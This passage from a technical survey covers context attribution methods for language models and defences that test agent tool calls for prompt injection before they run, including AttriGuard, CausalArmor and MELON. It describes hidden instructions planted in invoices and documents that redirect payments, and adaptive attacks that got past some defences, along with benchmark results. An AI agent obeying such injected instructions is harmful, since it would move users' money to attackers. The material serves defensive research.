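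The simplest solution is to choose the label in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues point out that an application that knows which label it needs can skip the search and retrieve only documents at or below that label. For payments that require a trusted context, the proxy could always run the model on the trusted documents alone. The search is more useful when nobody knows how the answer will be used. For example, a user may later forward an email to new recipients, and a less restrictive label would let more of them read it.

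### Tests with Llama 2

Siddiqui and colleagues tested the method on Meta's Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. For comparison, they asked each model which documents had influenced the answer, a baseline they call introspection.

The first test used synthetic personal records like those in the example above. Each of 64 questions came with 14 documents. With each model, the search returned exactly the right set of labels for 55 questions (85.94%). The introspection prompt used one question as a worked example, which left 63 for testing. The smaller model got one of them right (1.59%) and the larger model got eight (12.70%).

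This comparison favours the search in several ways. An exact match requires every minimal combination of documents, which is hard for a model to give in one reply. The search also scored the dataset's correct answer, not one the model had written. An additional step that uses Shapley values to remove irrelevant labels raised the search's score from 81% to 86%. The results were very sensitive to the tolerance λ, so a poor choice would lower them considerably.

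Siddiqui and colleagues treat the introspection score as a lower bound because it depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. The Llama 2 models also date from 2023, and the larger one was much better at introspection. The gap is therefore weak evidence of how a current model would perform. The search did equally well with both sizes, so the researchers suggest that a small model could run it for a larger one.

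The second test used 240 pairs of news articles, each with one trusted and one untrusted article. GPT-4 wrote 3,465 questions about them, and the system could drop the untrusted label for 647 of these questions. The next table gives the results in percent. "Label improvement" is the share of the 647 cases in which the search correctly dropped the label, and "missed labels" is how often it dropped a label that the answer needed.

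| | Exact match | Label improvement | Missed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, all relevant articles supplied | 74.69 | 56.72 | 22.73 |
| 70B, all relevant articles supplied | 73.45 | 39.26 | 18.59 |
| 7B, realistic retrieval | 63.78 | 49.77 | 30.30 |
| 70B, realistic retrieval | 64.50 | 39.88 | 26.08 |

Always keeping the untrusted label would be right on the other 2,818 questions, or 81%, which is higher than any exact-match score in the table. The search is useful only if correctly dropping a label in a few hundred cases is worth the errors it makes elsewhere.

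Those errors may also be more common than the last column suggests. With two labels, every error either keeps an unnecessary label or drops a necessary one. The first row implies 877 errors, of which 280 kept an unnecessary label, so the search must have dropped about 600 necessary labels, compared with 367 unnecessary ones. The paper defines missed labels as a share of the cases in which the system improved the label, which would give about 62%, not the published 22.73%. The published figure probably has a different denominator. Siddiqui and colleagues attribute the weaker results on this dataset to the automatically generated questions.

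The third test is the closest to a real agent. The researchers wrote 40 conversations in which a model looks things up on the web, in email or in a calendar and then answers the user. In 20 of them, the trusted result was enough. When the search scored the models' own answers, it improved the label in 17 of these 20 cases with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. Introspection improved it in 9 and 16, so on this simpler task the larger model's self-reports were nearly as useful. The search also dropped a necessary label once with the smaller model and twice with the larger one.

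They then compared the new answers with reference answers, scoring shared word sequences from 0 to 1. When the trusted result was enough, regeneration changed the score by less than 0.03. When the answer needed the untrusted result, wrongly leaving it out lowered the score by 0.34 for the smaller model and 0.31 for the larger one. None of the three tests measured resistance to prompt injection, so the case for security is based on the design.

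### Later work

Costa and colleagues say that FIDES could accommodate this approach, but they left it out for simplicity. The closest successor, *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), chooses the documents before the model acts. A screener reads the full history and picks the passages that seem relevant to the next step. The system joins their labels and redacts everything more restrictive than the joined label before the main model writes a tool call. If the call's label breaks the policy, the user has to approve it.

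Zhong and colleagues object that the label search could require 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels. These figures are 2⁴ and 2⁶, the numbers of subsets of four and six labels. But if the six levels form a single order, from most to least trusted, the search needs at most five tests. The objection is stronger when many sources have separate labels. Zhong and colleagues also point out that Siddiqui and colleagues label only the response and don't follow labels through later tool calls. In RTBAS, each tool result inherits the label of the call that requested it.

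One version of the screener uses a language model to judge relevance. The other uses a small neural network trained on attention scores, which indicate how strongly a model's output draws on each part of its input. Zhong and colleagues state that a screener's mistakes can't compromise security, because the main model never receives the redacted text. But the screener processes that text, so the text can influence what the screener keeps. The guarantee for regeneration has the same limit.

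On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS blocked every attack that violated its policy. Without attacks, the share of completed tasks fell by 10% with the judge model and 7.4% with the attention method. Slack was the hardest environment, with 22% and 33% of tasks completed, because many of its tasks require acting on untrusted web pages. These tests skipped any call that needed approval, so a user who approved some of those calls could complete more tasks. On the banking tasks, the judge version roughly doubled the average cost from 1.5 to 3.2 cents and the time from 4.4 to 9.7 seconds.

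Zhong and colleagues also checked how accurate the labels were on 37 hand-written tasks involving private data. The judge model identified exactly the right categories of data for 70% of tool calls. The attention method did so for 57.3%, which is hardly more accurate than the join rule, which assumes that each call used all the private data in the context and was right for 56.7%.

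## Scoring sources by removing them at random: ContextCite

The label search finds sets of documents that are enough to produce an answer, but it doesn't measure how much each document contributed. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) estimate this by removing parts of the context at random and fitting a simple formula to the results. They call the task *context attribution*.

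### From random removals to scores

The procedure has six steps:

1. Divide the context into *sources*. These can be documents, paragraphs or single words, but the researchers mostly use sentences.
2. Keep each source with probability 1/2 and delete the others. Write the outcome as a list v of ones and zeros. In the payment example, v = (1, 0, 1, 1) means that only the supplier record D2 is missing.
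3. Give the model the shortened context and compute f(v), the probability of the original response. The model doesn't write anything new in this step. It only assigns a probability to each token already on record.
4. Convert the probability to a *logit*, ln(p / (1 − p)). A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but a logit can be any number, so a sum of separate effects can describe it better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 32 times, then fit the formula logit f(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d, where d is the number of sources.
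6. Use each weight w as the score of its source.

A *surrogate model* is a simple formula that imitates a complicated model. ContextCite's surrogate is linear, so its weights are easy to interpret. The quantity p / (1 − p) is the odds of the response, so a score of 2 means including the source multiplies the odds by e², or about 7.4.

The fit uses LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to |w₁| + … + |w_d|. The penalty sets the weights of most unhelpful sources to exactly zero, which suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. LASSO also keeps the number of ablations low. If k of the d sources matter, the number needed grows in proportion to k log d. In one of the paper's examples, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

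Step 3 also works on part of a response, with everything the model wrote before that part held fixed. A proxy could therefore score the sources separately for the choice of payment tool and for the account number, using the same runs for both.

### Two tests of the scores

Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate the scores by how well they predict further ablations. The first test, the *top-k log-probability drop*, removes the k sources with the highest scores. For a context C and a response R,

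top-k drop = ln p(R | C) − ln p(R | C without the k top sources).

A larger drop means the method found more important sources. The second test, the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), covers all the sources. It draws new random ablations, predicts the result of each by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and computes the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities. An LDS of 1 means the predictions rank the ablations in the same order as the actual probabilities. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) lists both tests among the existing measures for context attribution methods.

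The main experiments used Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. TyDi QA has questions about a Wikipedia article, Hotpot QA has questions that require facts from several documents, and CNN DailyMail has news stories to summarise. On average, their contexts contained 166, 42 and 32 sentences. The researchers compared ContextCite with four other methods:

- leave-one-out;
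- average attention, which adds up how strongly the model's attention links each source to the response;
- gradients, which measure how sensitive the response's probability is to small changes in the numbers that represent each token;
- similarity of meaning between the source and the response.

With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods on both tests, and using 64, 128 or 256 could improve its results further. Attention came close with Llama-3-8B but did poorly with Phi-3-mini. Leave-one-out is the best possible method for finding the single source whose removal matters most, but it needs one run per source, or about 166 for an average TyDi QA article. ContextCite's LDS was lower when the sources were single words rather than sentences, possibly because words depend on each other more.

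The ContextCite paper also tested the method on prompt injections planted in the context. ContextCite ranked the injection first more than 95% of the time. Two of the attack sets contained only 20 and 22 examples, and the paper describes misses in both, so the figure is rough. In one miss, a hidden instruction made the model mention the wrong kind of pool in an otherwise accurate answer about a pool player. ContextCite still ranked the instruction among the top three sources. Attacks that change one detail of a legitimate answer, such as the account number in a payment, may be harder to find than those that replace the answer.

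### The duplicated account number

Suppose the model gives Harlow Paper's account number with probability 0.96 when it has both the invoice D1 and the supplier record D2, 0.95 without D1, 0.94 without D2 and 0.02 without either. The last two columns of the table show the predictions of a linear surrogate fitted to the logits of these four probabilities. The fit leaves out the LASSO penalty, which would shrink the weights slightly.

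| Context | Probability | Drop in log-probability | Logit | Fitted logit | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 and D2 | 0.96 | – | 3.18 | 4.78 | 0.99 |
| Without D1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 2.94 | 1.34 | 0.79 |
| Without D2 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 2.75 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| Without both | 0.02 | 3.87 | −3.89 | −2.29 | 0.09 |

In leave-one-out, removing D1 causes a drop of 0.01 and removing D2 a drop of 0.02, so an auditor might dismiss both. The linear fit gives them scores of 3.44 and 3.63, well above the newsletter's. The fit reveals D1's influence because some of the random contexts lack D2. Adding D1 raises the logit by 6.64 in those contexts but by only 0.23 when D2 is present, and D1's score is the average of the two.

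However, this average describes neither situation. The formula is off by about 1.60 on every logit, because a sum of separate effects can't represent "either document is enough". It predicts that deleting the invoice would reduce the probability from 0.99 to 0.79, but the probability actually falls from 0.96 to 0.95. An auditor who read the score of 3.44 as the effect of deleting the invoice from this context would greatly overestimate that effect.

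Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of failure when many sources contain the same information. They suggest checking the surrogate on a few held-back ablations, for example by computing the LDS. In this example, though, the LDS is a perfect 1, because the formula puts the four contexts in the right order. The top-k drops are also the largest possible, 0.02 for one source and 3.87 for two. A proxy should therefore check the size of the errors on the held-back ablations as well as the order.

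An additional term for the two documents together fixes the formula:

logit f(v) = −3.89 + 6.64v₁ + 6.84v₂ − 6.41v₁v₂

The negative last term shows that the documents can largely substitute for each other. Joint causes, such as the amount and the policy note D3, would have a positive term. With many sources, there are too many combinations to fit a term for each. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) relies on the fact that important interactions among many sources usually contain smaller ones that also matter. It fits decision trees to the model's outputs under masking and extracts the important interactions from the trees. It reconstructed outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that give each source a single score, and it needed a tenth as many model runs as SPEX, an earlier method for finding interactions.

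### What a score depends on

The scores also depend on how the proxy divides the context. If an inbox search returns the invoice and a copy of the supplier record as one source, deleting that source lowers the log-probability by 3.87, so even leave-one-out detects its influence. If the proxy splits the policy note into sentences, two sentences that state the same rule may each get a low leave-one-out score. Both divisions are valid, but the scores measure the influence of different pieces of text, so a report should state what counted as one source.

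ContextCite deletes the text of a removed source and mentions replacing it with a placeholder as an alternative. Some later methods keep the text but block the model's attention to it, so that the remaining tokens keep their positions. This requires control over the model's internals. A proxy that edits requests to a hosted model may have to leave an empty tool result, because some interfaces reject a tool call that has no result.

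Deletion can change what the remaining text means. The ContextCite paper gives this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the second sentence makes "he" refer to John. Similarly, if a policy note says "Payments above £5,000 need a second approval. Use the hold tool for these", deleting the first sentence could make "these" seem to refer to payments listed in the previous document. The resulting change in the model's behaviour would come partly from the new meaning.

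Even when every shortened context reads naturally, a typical one lacks about half of the sources. A source's score describes its average effect across such contexts, which may differ a lot from its effect in the context the model actually had. LIME, the older method that ContextCite adapts, can give more weight to contexts with few sources removed. This makes the fit more local, but gives less weight to contexts that lack both copies of the account number.

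Finally, a score measures only a source's direct effect, because the model's earlier statements stay in place. Suppose a document says that a man was born in 1990, and the model writes, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, the first is still there, so the model can work out the age without the document. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses this in agent conversations by tracing an output to earlier text, then tracing that text to its own sources, and so on. It applied ContextCite this way with four models on simulated customer-service tasks. Each use of ContextCite took 64 runs over the conversation, while attention-based methods took one.

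### Contributing and supporting

ContextCite's scores are *contributive*, meaning they measure how much the output depends on each source, whereas *corroborative* methods look for sources that support the output. If the assistant misreads the account number in the supplier record and pays the wrong account, a corroborative method may find nothing, because no document contains the wrong number. A contributive method should find the supplier record, which the auditor needs to check.

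Conversely, a document may fully support a statement and still score near zero if the model would have written the same thing from its training alone.

The two kinds of attribution are useful together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the sources behind a statement don't support it, the statement is more likely to be false. They had Llama-3-8B answer 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, then asked it whether its answers were correct. The model distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when it saw only the top-scored sources than when it saw the whole context. To check a payment the same way, a proxy could find the sources that produced the account number and then check whether company policy lets them determine it.

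### Longer contexts: TracLLM

The ContextCite experiments included only examples that fit into Llama-3-8B's window of 8,192 tokens. The median step in the recorded coding sessions had a context more than ten times as long. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, address longer contexts by searching for a fixed number K of important passages instead of scoring every passage. With 200 passages and K = 5, the search works as follows:

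1. Divide the passages into eight groups of 25.
2. Score each group, for example with Shapley values, by adding the groups to the context in random orders and measuring how much each one raises the probability of the output.
3. Keep the five best groups, discard the others and split the survivors in half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each of the five groups is a single passage.

TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions, because a passage that matters only together with another adds nothing in many of the random orders. It also scores each passage with several methods and keeps the highest score.

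Wang and colleagues prove that, if K is large enough, the search finds every responsible passage in two idealised cases. In the first, the output appears only if all the responsible passages are present, as with the amount and the policy note. In the second, any one of them is enough, as with the two copies of the account number. Real decisions can mix the two cases, which the proof doesn't cover.

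The evaluation used Llama-3.1-8B and planted attacks. In the prompt injection tests, the researchers inserted the same malicious instruction five times into documents that averaged over 10,000 words. In the knowledge corruption tests, they added five false texts per question to the database from which the system retrieved 50 texts. Each method had to name five passages. The table below shows results for one dataset from each kind of test, MuSiQue for injections and HotpotQA for false texts. It also includes two attention-based methods, AT2 and AttnTrace. Precision is the share of named passages that were malicious, and times are averages per output on A100 processors.

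| Method | Precision, injections | Seconds | Precision, false texts | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own citations | 0.22 | 2.2 | 0.68 | 0.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Each passage alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AT2 | 0.87 | 2.6 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 21.7 | 0.95 | 8.1 |

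Leave-one-out does badly for the same reason as in the payment example: after it removes one copy of the instruction, four remain. ContextCite ran with 500 ablations instead of its default of 64 so that it would use about as much compute as TracLLM. With the default, it would take roughly an eighth of the time but would probably lose some accuracy.

The method in the third row gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the output is. It finds the injections as precisely as TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time, so these attacks may not justify all of TracLLM's extra computation. The simpler method works because each planted passage is enough by itself to cause the output. If two passages cause an output only together, neither may stand out alone, and a search over combinations is then worth the extra time.

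### Learning from attention

Several successors avoid most of the extra runs by using the model's attention weights, as one of the RTBAS screeners does. A model has many attention heads, each with its own weights, and some are much more informative about influence than others. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduces AT2, which learns how much to rely on each head. It learns this from the measured effects of 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 examples, which take about as much computation as 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a new response takes less than half the time of a single run.

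In tests on question answering and summarization, AT2 performed about as well as using many ablations to fit a new surrogate for each response. It did nearly as well when trained on a general dataset instead of examples from the task itself. A company that runs its own model and audits thousands of actions could therefore quickly save more compute than the training used. However, AT2's score is only a prediction of what ablation would show, since AT2 doesn't run the ablation.

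*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) requires no such training. It deals with two weaknesses of average attention. First, only a few tokens in a passage carry a useful signal, so it averages attention over only the five tokens that receive the most. Second, attention spreads out when several passages would each produce the same output, another case of overdetermination. AttnTrace therefore draws 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, measures attention within each and averages the results. Competing passages appear together less often in these subsets, so each one stands out more.

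AttnTrace has the highest precision in the table and takes 5 to 6% as long as TracLLM. It also did about as well as TracLLM when two malicious passages worked only in combination. When those passages were false texts, AttnTrace found 99% of them in 9 seconds, while TracLLM found 91% in 150 seconds. These tests measure how well a method finds planted attacks, not whether its scores predict the effect of removing an ordinary invoice or policy note.

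A different successor improves leave-one-out itself. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect of deleting each token separately, and the number of model evaluations it needs doesn't depend on the length of the context. For a permitted error ε, that number grows in proportion to √log(1/ε) / ε, so halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations. The method applies random combinations of small suppressions to the tokens, measures how the output responds, and extrapolates to the complete removal of one token.

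The guarantee assumes that the more complicated terms in this extrapolation shrink quickly, which Liaw and colleagues checked on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Each evaluation also computes derivatives inside the model, so it takes more computation than an ordinary run. The method still estimates leave-one-out scores, so even a perfect estimate would give the same drops, 0.01 for the invoice and 0.02 for the supplier record.

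### Scoring a response through a hosted model

ContextCite needs the probability of the recorded response under each shortened context. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes this requirement as full access to the model's logit distributions, and its experiments therefore ran ContextCite on a local machine. The algorithm actually needs only the probabilities of the recorded tokens, but many hosted interfaces don't provide those either. They return probabilities only for text the model has just generated, or none at all.

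Estimating the probabilities from repeated calls, with 32 contexts and 20 responses for each, takes 640 requests to explain one payment. If all 20 responses for a context agree, the estimated probability is 0 or 1 and its logit is infinite, so the proxy also needs a correction, such as adding 0.5 to the count of each outcome.

For such models, TracLLM has an option that needs less computation. It compares each new output with the original using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. This works well when an attack changes most of the words in an answer. A forged account number changes only one argument of a payment call, so the BLEU score could stay high. For tool calls, the proxy can instead check whether the tool and the account number match the original.

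AttnTrace can also use a stand-in model with open internals. Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace GPT-5's outputs on documents that each contained three injected instructions. AttnTrace found 92% of the malicious passages, compared with 93% when Llama had written the outputs. When the researchers removed the top five passages and ran GPT-5 again, the attack's success rate fell from 60% to zero.

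The scores show what would have influenced Llama, while the rerun is direct evidence about GPT-5. The injected instructions also stated the question and the wrong answer explicitly, so two models could easily respond to them in the same way. A policy note might affect the two models' choice of payment tool differently. A proxy that uses a stand-in model to identify suspect sources should therefore remove those sources from the original request and check how the hosted model responds. It should remove them together as well as one at a time, in case they duplicate each other.

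## Testing a tool call before it runs: AttriGuard and CausalArmor

As with the label search, a proxy can hold a tool call back while it tests what led to it, and stop a payment that a hidden instruction seems to have caused. The test is also easier before the call runs, because the proxy has the exact context and the same version of the model is still running. No tool has to run again, since the proxy only needs to check which call the model proposes when the context changes. However, each test delays the action.

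### AttriGuard: keeping the facts, weakening the instructions

AttriGuard depends on a difference between informing an action and directing it. In an ordinary payment, the user's request is the reason to pay and the invoice supplies details. In a prompt injection, outside text supplies the reason too. He and colleagues therefore rewrite external text so that it keeps its facts but loses much of its power to direct the model, then check whether the model still makes the call:

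1. The acting model proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it.
2. A second language model rewrites the tool results that have arrived since the last step.
3. AttriGuard sends the acting model the user's request, the agent's own earlier messages and calls in their original form, and the rewritten tool results. This is the *shadow run*.
4. If the shadow run contains an equivalent call, AttriGuard executes the held call. If not, it returns an empty result and a warning to focus on the user's task.

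The default rewriting has two parts. The first turns code-like structures, which resemble tool calls, into plain sentences. The second deletes passages that claim to be messages to the assistant and changes commands into descriptions, so "You must pay this today" might become "The text states that payment is due today". An optional third part removes reasons that make an action look necessary.

Names, numbers and dates have to stay the same, so the shadow run can still copy Harlow Paper's account number from the invoice D1. It would also copy a forged number, so a false invoice with no hidden instruction would probably pass.

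The policy note D3 causes the opposite problem. AttriGuard treats tool results as untrusted, so if the assistant fetched the note with a tool, the rewriting weakens the note too. If the model then chooses the ordinary payment tool in the shadow run, AttriGuard would block the correct call to the approval tool. An auditor could use that result, because it reveals an implicit flow from the note, but a proxy that enforces the test would have to exempt trusted sources.

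Ideally, AttriGuard would measure how much the original wording raises the log-probability of the call c:

control effect(c) = log P(c | original text) − log P(c | rewritten text)

Hosted models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard only checks whether the call survives in a rerun.

### Fixed history and loose matching

AttriGuard gives the shadow run the original run's history at every step so that, apart from random variation, only the rewriting can change the next call. If the shadow run instead started from the user's request and chose its own steps, it might search the inbox and then look up the supplier record, while the original run did the reverse. Their calls would differ at both steps even though no document had directed either run, and such differences would accumulate.

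Exact matching would still reject many harmless calls, because one run may describe the payment as "March invoice" and the other as "Invoice for March". AttriGuard applies three checks in order. If no shadow call uses the same tool, the held call fails. If one uses the same tool with the same arguments, ignoring formatting, the held call passes. If only the arguments differ, a language model judges whether the held call fits the user's task, given the shadow calls.

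The judge may accept a call that the shadow run didn't make, if it looks like a logical step in the task. A call can therefore survive because the model repeated it or because the judge accepted it, and only the first is a counterfactual result. A proxy that uses the test for attribution should record which check the call passed.

He and colleagues measured the effect of these choices with GPT-4.1-mini. When there was no attack, the default version completed 70.6% of tasks, compared with 64.7% when only exact matches passed. An agent that acted directly on the rewritten text, with no original run, completed 61.8%, because rewriting can damage details that the tools need. With only the first part of the rewriting, the agent completed 76.5% of tasks, but 12.2% of attacks succeeded.

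### AttriGuard's results

The main tests used Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. On AgentDojo, four kinds of fixed attack had a 0% success rate against AttriGuard. He and colleagues report a utility loss of about 3%, but Gemini completed more tasks with AttriGuard than without it, while Llama lost roughly 20% on the travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls.

The paper's abstract claims 0% attack success on two benchmarks, but its results on the second, Agent Security Bench, contradict this. Average attack success there fell from 52.1% to 17.0% with Gemini, from 86.1% to 51.6% with Qwen, and only from 43.9% to 38.2% with Llama. He and colleagues explain that this benchmark counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user asked for it. They call such tasks a "non-trivial fraction", so it is unclear how much of the remaining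 17 to 52% these tasks explain.

The acting model used about twice as many tokens with Llama, and tasks took about three times as long with either Llama or Gemini. The token count doesn't include tokens used by the models that rewrite and judge.

Fixed attacks are a weak test, because a real attacker can revise a hidden text after it fails. The AttriGuard paper therefore also tests adaptive attacks, in which an automated attacker knew how the defence worked and could use its responses over up to 200 attempts per case. These attacks succeeded in four of 61 cases (6.6%) with Gemini 2.5 and six (9.8%) with Llama. AttriGuard used its strongest rewriting in these tests, not the default. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes.

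All the successful attacks aimed to make the agent open a particular website. Opening a page can plausibly be part of many tasks, so a mild suggestion was enough, and the rewriting had little to weaken.

### CausalArmor: comparing a document with the request

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, delete text instead of weakening it. Their system tests only consequential calls, such as those that send messages or write files. For such a call Y in context C, it computes a leave-one-out score for the user's request and for each tool result:

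Δ(X) = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

It divides each score by the number of tokens in Y, because longer outputs tend to produce larger differences. It then flags a tool result S if

Δ(S) / |Y| > Δ(request) / |Y| − τ

where τ is a margin that the developer sets. At the default, τ = 0, the system flags any tool result that contributes more to the call than the user's request does. Dividing by length makes no difference in that case, since both sides have the same divisor. It matters for other margins, where a larger τ flags more text.

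The next table applies the rule to three invented payment calls of 40 tokens each. The first three numeric columns are natural log-probabilities, and the last two are the scores per token.

| Call | Full context | Without request | Without invoice | Request | Invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Harlow Paper; the supplier record also has the number | −2.0 | −16.0 | −2.4 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Pay a stranger, as a hidden instruction in the invoice demands | −4.0 | −8.0 | −52.0 | 0.10 | 1.20 |
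| Pay Harlow Paper; only the invoice has the number | −2.0 | −16.0 | −22.0 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

In the second row, deleting the invoice lowers the log-probability by 48, or 1.20 per token, while deleting the request lowers it by only 4, or 0.10 per token. CausalArmor correctly flags the invoice. It also flags the invoice in the third row, although the user asked for this payment. Without the invoice, each of the eight random digits in the account number has a probability of about 1 in 10, which accounts for 8 × ln 10, or about 18.4, of the drop of 20. The rule is therefore very sensitive to any long number that the user didn't supply.

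The task can continue after a flag. CausalArmor has another language model remove instructions from the flagged text while preserving relevant facts, and then prompts the acting model for a new call. In the third row, the account number should remain in the cleaned text, so the payment can go ahead.

On AgentDojo, Kim and colleagues tested three attack templates with three acting models. With CausalArmor, at most 0.62% of attacks succeeded, compared with 2.3 to 32.5% without a defence. When there were no attacks, task completion with CausalArmor rose from 53.6% to 56.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 89.4% to 82.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 92.8% to 86.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. Tasks took 22 to 30% longer.

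In the retail tasks of DoomArena, another agent security benchmark, a language model acts as the attacker, reading the conversation and changing the product catalogue in response. CausalArmor reduced attack success with Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9% to 3.7%, while task completion without attacks fell only from 73.6% to 71.0%. The attacker in the AttriGuard tests also knew the defence, so CausalArmor's 3.7% and AttriGuard's 6.6% don't show which system is more robust.

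Like any leave-one-out test, this one can miss cases of overdetermination, such as a hidden instruction that appears in two emails. Kim and colleagues argue that attacks in natural language usually concentrate their influence in one passage, but suggest scoring groups of passages as future work.

### What a stand-in model can show

Kim and colleagues computed these scores with Gemma-3-12B instead of Gemini 3 Pro, because the smaller open model can provide the necessary probabilities. In one batch of requests, Gemma scores the call with each source removed in turn.

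CausalArmor cites work by Liu and colleagues, who found a correlation of 0.94 between leave-one-out scores from models that differed tenfold in size. CausalArmor's own test kept Gemini 3 Pro as the acting model and varied the proxy. Proxies with more than 8 billion parameters detected most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion detected nearly all.

This check shows that a stand-in can be a good alarm, but it doesn't compare the stand-in's scores with Gemini's, which the researchers couldn't compute at scale. As in the AttnTrace tests, success with blatant instructions is weak evidence of success in subtler cases. Suppose the acting model uses the approval tool for every payment, while Gemma uses it only when the policy note tells it to. Gemma would give the note a high score even though the note didn't influence the acting model's decision. If the acting model instead followed a hint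 that Gemma ignored, Gemma's score for the hint would be too low.

CausalArmor provides direct evidence about the acting model only when it cleans the flagged text and queries that model again. If the model no longer proposes the payment, the changes probably mattered. Any of the changes CausalArmor made for the new request could explain the difference, so to attribute it to the invoice alone, an auditor would have to change only the invoice and repeat the request.

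### MELON: removing the request

AttriGuard and CausalArmor keep the user's request in the rerun that tests a document. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a neutral task, such as summarising the tool results and carrying out any instructions in them. The model receives all the tool results joined into one text, without the agent's earlier messages and calls. MELON stores the tool calls that the model makes in this masked run and raises an alarm if the original run proposes a similar call at the same step or later. It checks later steps because a hijacked agent may finish some of the user's work first.

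If the model still makes a call after AttriGuard weakens the documents, the call probably came from the user's request. MELON removes the user's request instead, so a call the model still makes probably came from the documents.

Exact matching blocks legitimate calls in AttriGuard, but in MELON it would miss attacks, because the two runs may send an email to the same attacker with different subject lines. MELON instead compares short descriptions of the calls, using a model that measures similarity of meaning, and ignores some arguments, such as the body of an email. When Zhu and colleagues compared the accompanying text as well as the calls, the strongest attack's success rate rose from 0.95% to 17.33%.

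With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced average attack success from 16.06% to 0.24%, but it also reduced task completion without attacks from 80.4% to 68.0%. In the adaptive tests by He and colleagues, 82% of attacks on Gemini got past MELON.

The neutral task tells the model to follow instructions in the text, so a call in the masked run proves only that the documents can trigger the call under that prompt, not that they did so while the user's request was in the context. For example, an honest invoice usually asks for payment, so the model might try to pay it in a masked run.

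The table shows what one would expect from each kind of change in the payment example:

| Situation | Delete the document | Weaken its instructions | Replace the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest invoice is the only source of the account number | The call changes | The call survives | The call disappears, unless the model treats the invoice as an instruction |
| A hidden instruction orders a payment to a stranger | The call disappears | The call disappears | The call survives |
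| The invoice has a forged account number and no hidden instruction | The call changes | The call survives | As for the honest invoice |

Deleting a document tests whether the call depends on anything in it, including facts. Weakening the document tests whether the call depends on the document's instructions. Replacing the user's request tests whether the documents can produce the call without that request. The honest and forged invoices give the same results in every column because none of the tests checks whether a fact is true.

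*AgentSentry* (2026) combines two of these changes. It reruns a step under four conditions, pairing the original or masked request with the original or cleaned tool result. If the request is masked and a payment appears with the original invoice but not with the cleaned one, something the cleaning removed can produce the payment without the user's request.

### Legitimate sources that look like attacks

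In the third call of the CausalArmor example, only the invoice has the number. This situation is common, and *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tests it with 24 constructed cases. In one, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice, whose account number appears either in the request or in the result of a legitimate lookup. The user's permission, the call and its intended effect are identical in both versions.

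CausalArmor's code wasn't available for this test, so the researchers rebuilt its score from the published formula. Moving the value from the request to the tool made the call look more like an attack in all 24 cases, whether Llama-3.3-70B or Gemma-3-12B computed the score. At the default margin, the move changed the decision from allow to flag in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma.

Unauthorised calls, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice, scored worse on average than authorised ones, but the harmless move shifted the score more than the change in authorisation did. When Ahad and colleagues set the margin so that it flagged no authorised calls, it caught only 25% of the unauthorised calls with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma. The score measures where support for a call comes from, as its designers intended, and not whether the call is authorised.

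In the same cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, even though it keeps the account number and weakens only the instructions. The confidence interval for the difference includes zero, so the data don't show that it treats either kind more strictly. The judge blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66% of the authorised ones, but 57.5% of unauthorised calls never reached it because the model had proposed exactly the same call in the shadow run. Ahad and colleagues didn't establish why the model repeated those calls. The rewritten text may still have partly directed it.

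Complete runs were more informative than these constructed comparisons. On 14 ordinary tasks with conflicting text in the tool results, AttriGuard reduced the number of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 17 of 70 to 2. The agent still did what the user wanted in 12 of the 13 runs where AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised proposal, but in none of the nine where it blocked an authorised one.

The runs also exposed a fault in the tested version. After some blocks, the next group of calls ran untested, which affected 18 of 168 consequential calls. A proxy should therefore log whether it tested each call as well as whether it allowed it.

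### Influence already in the model's reasoning

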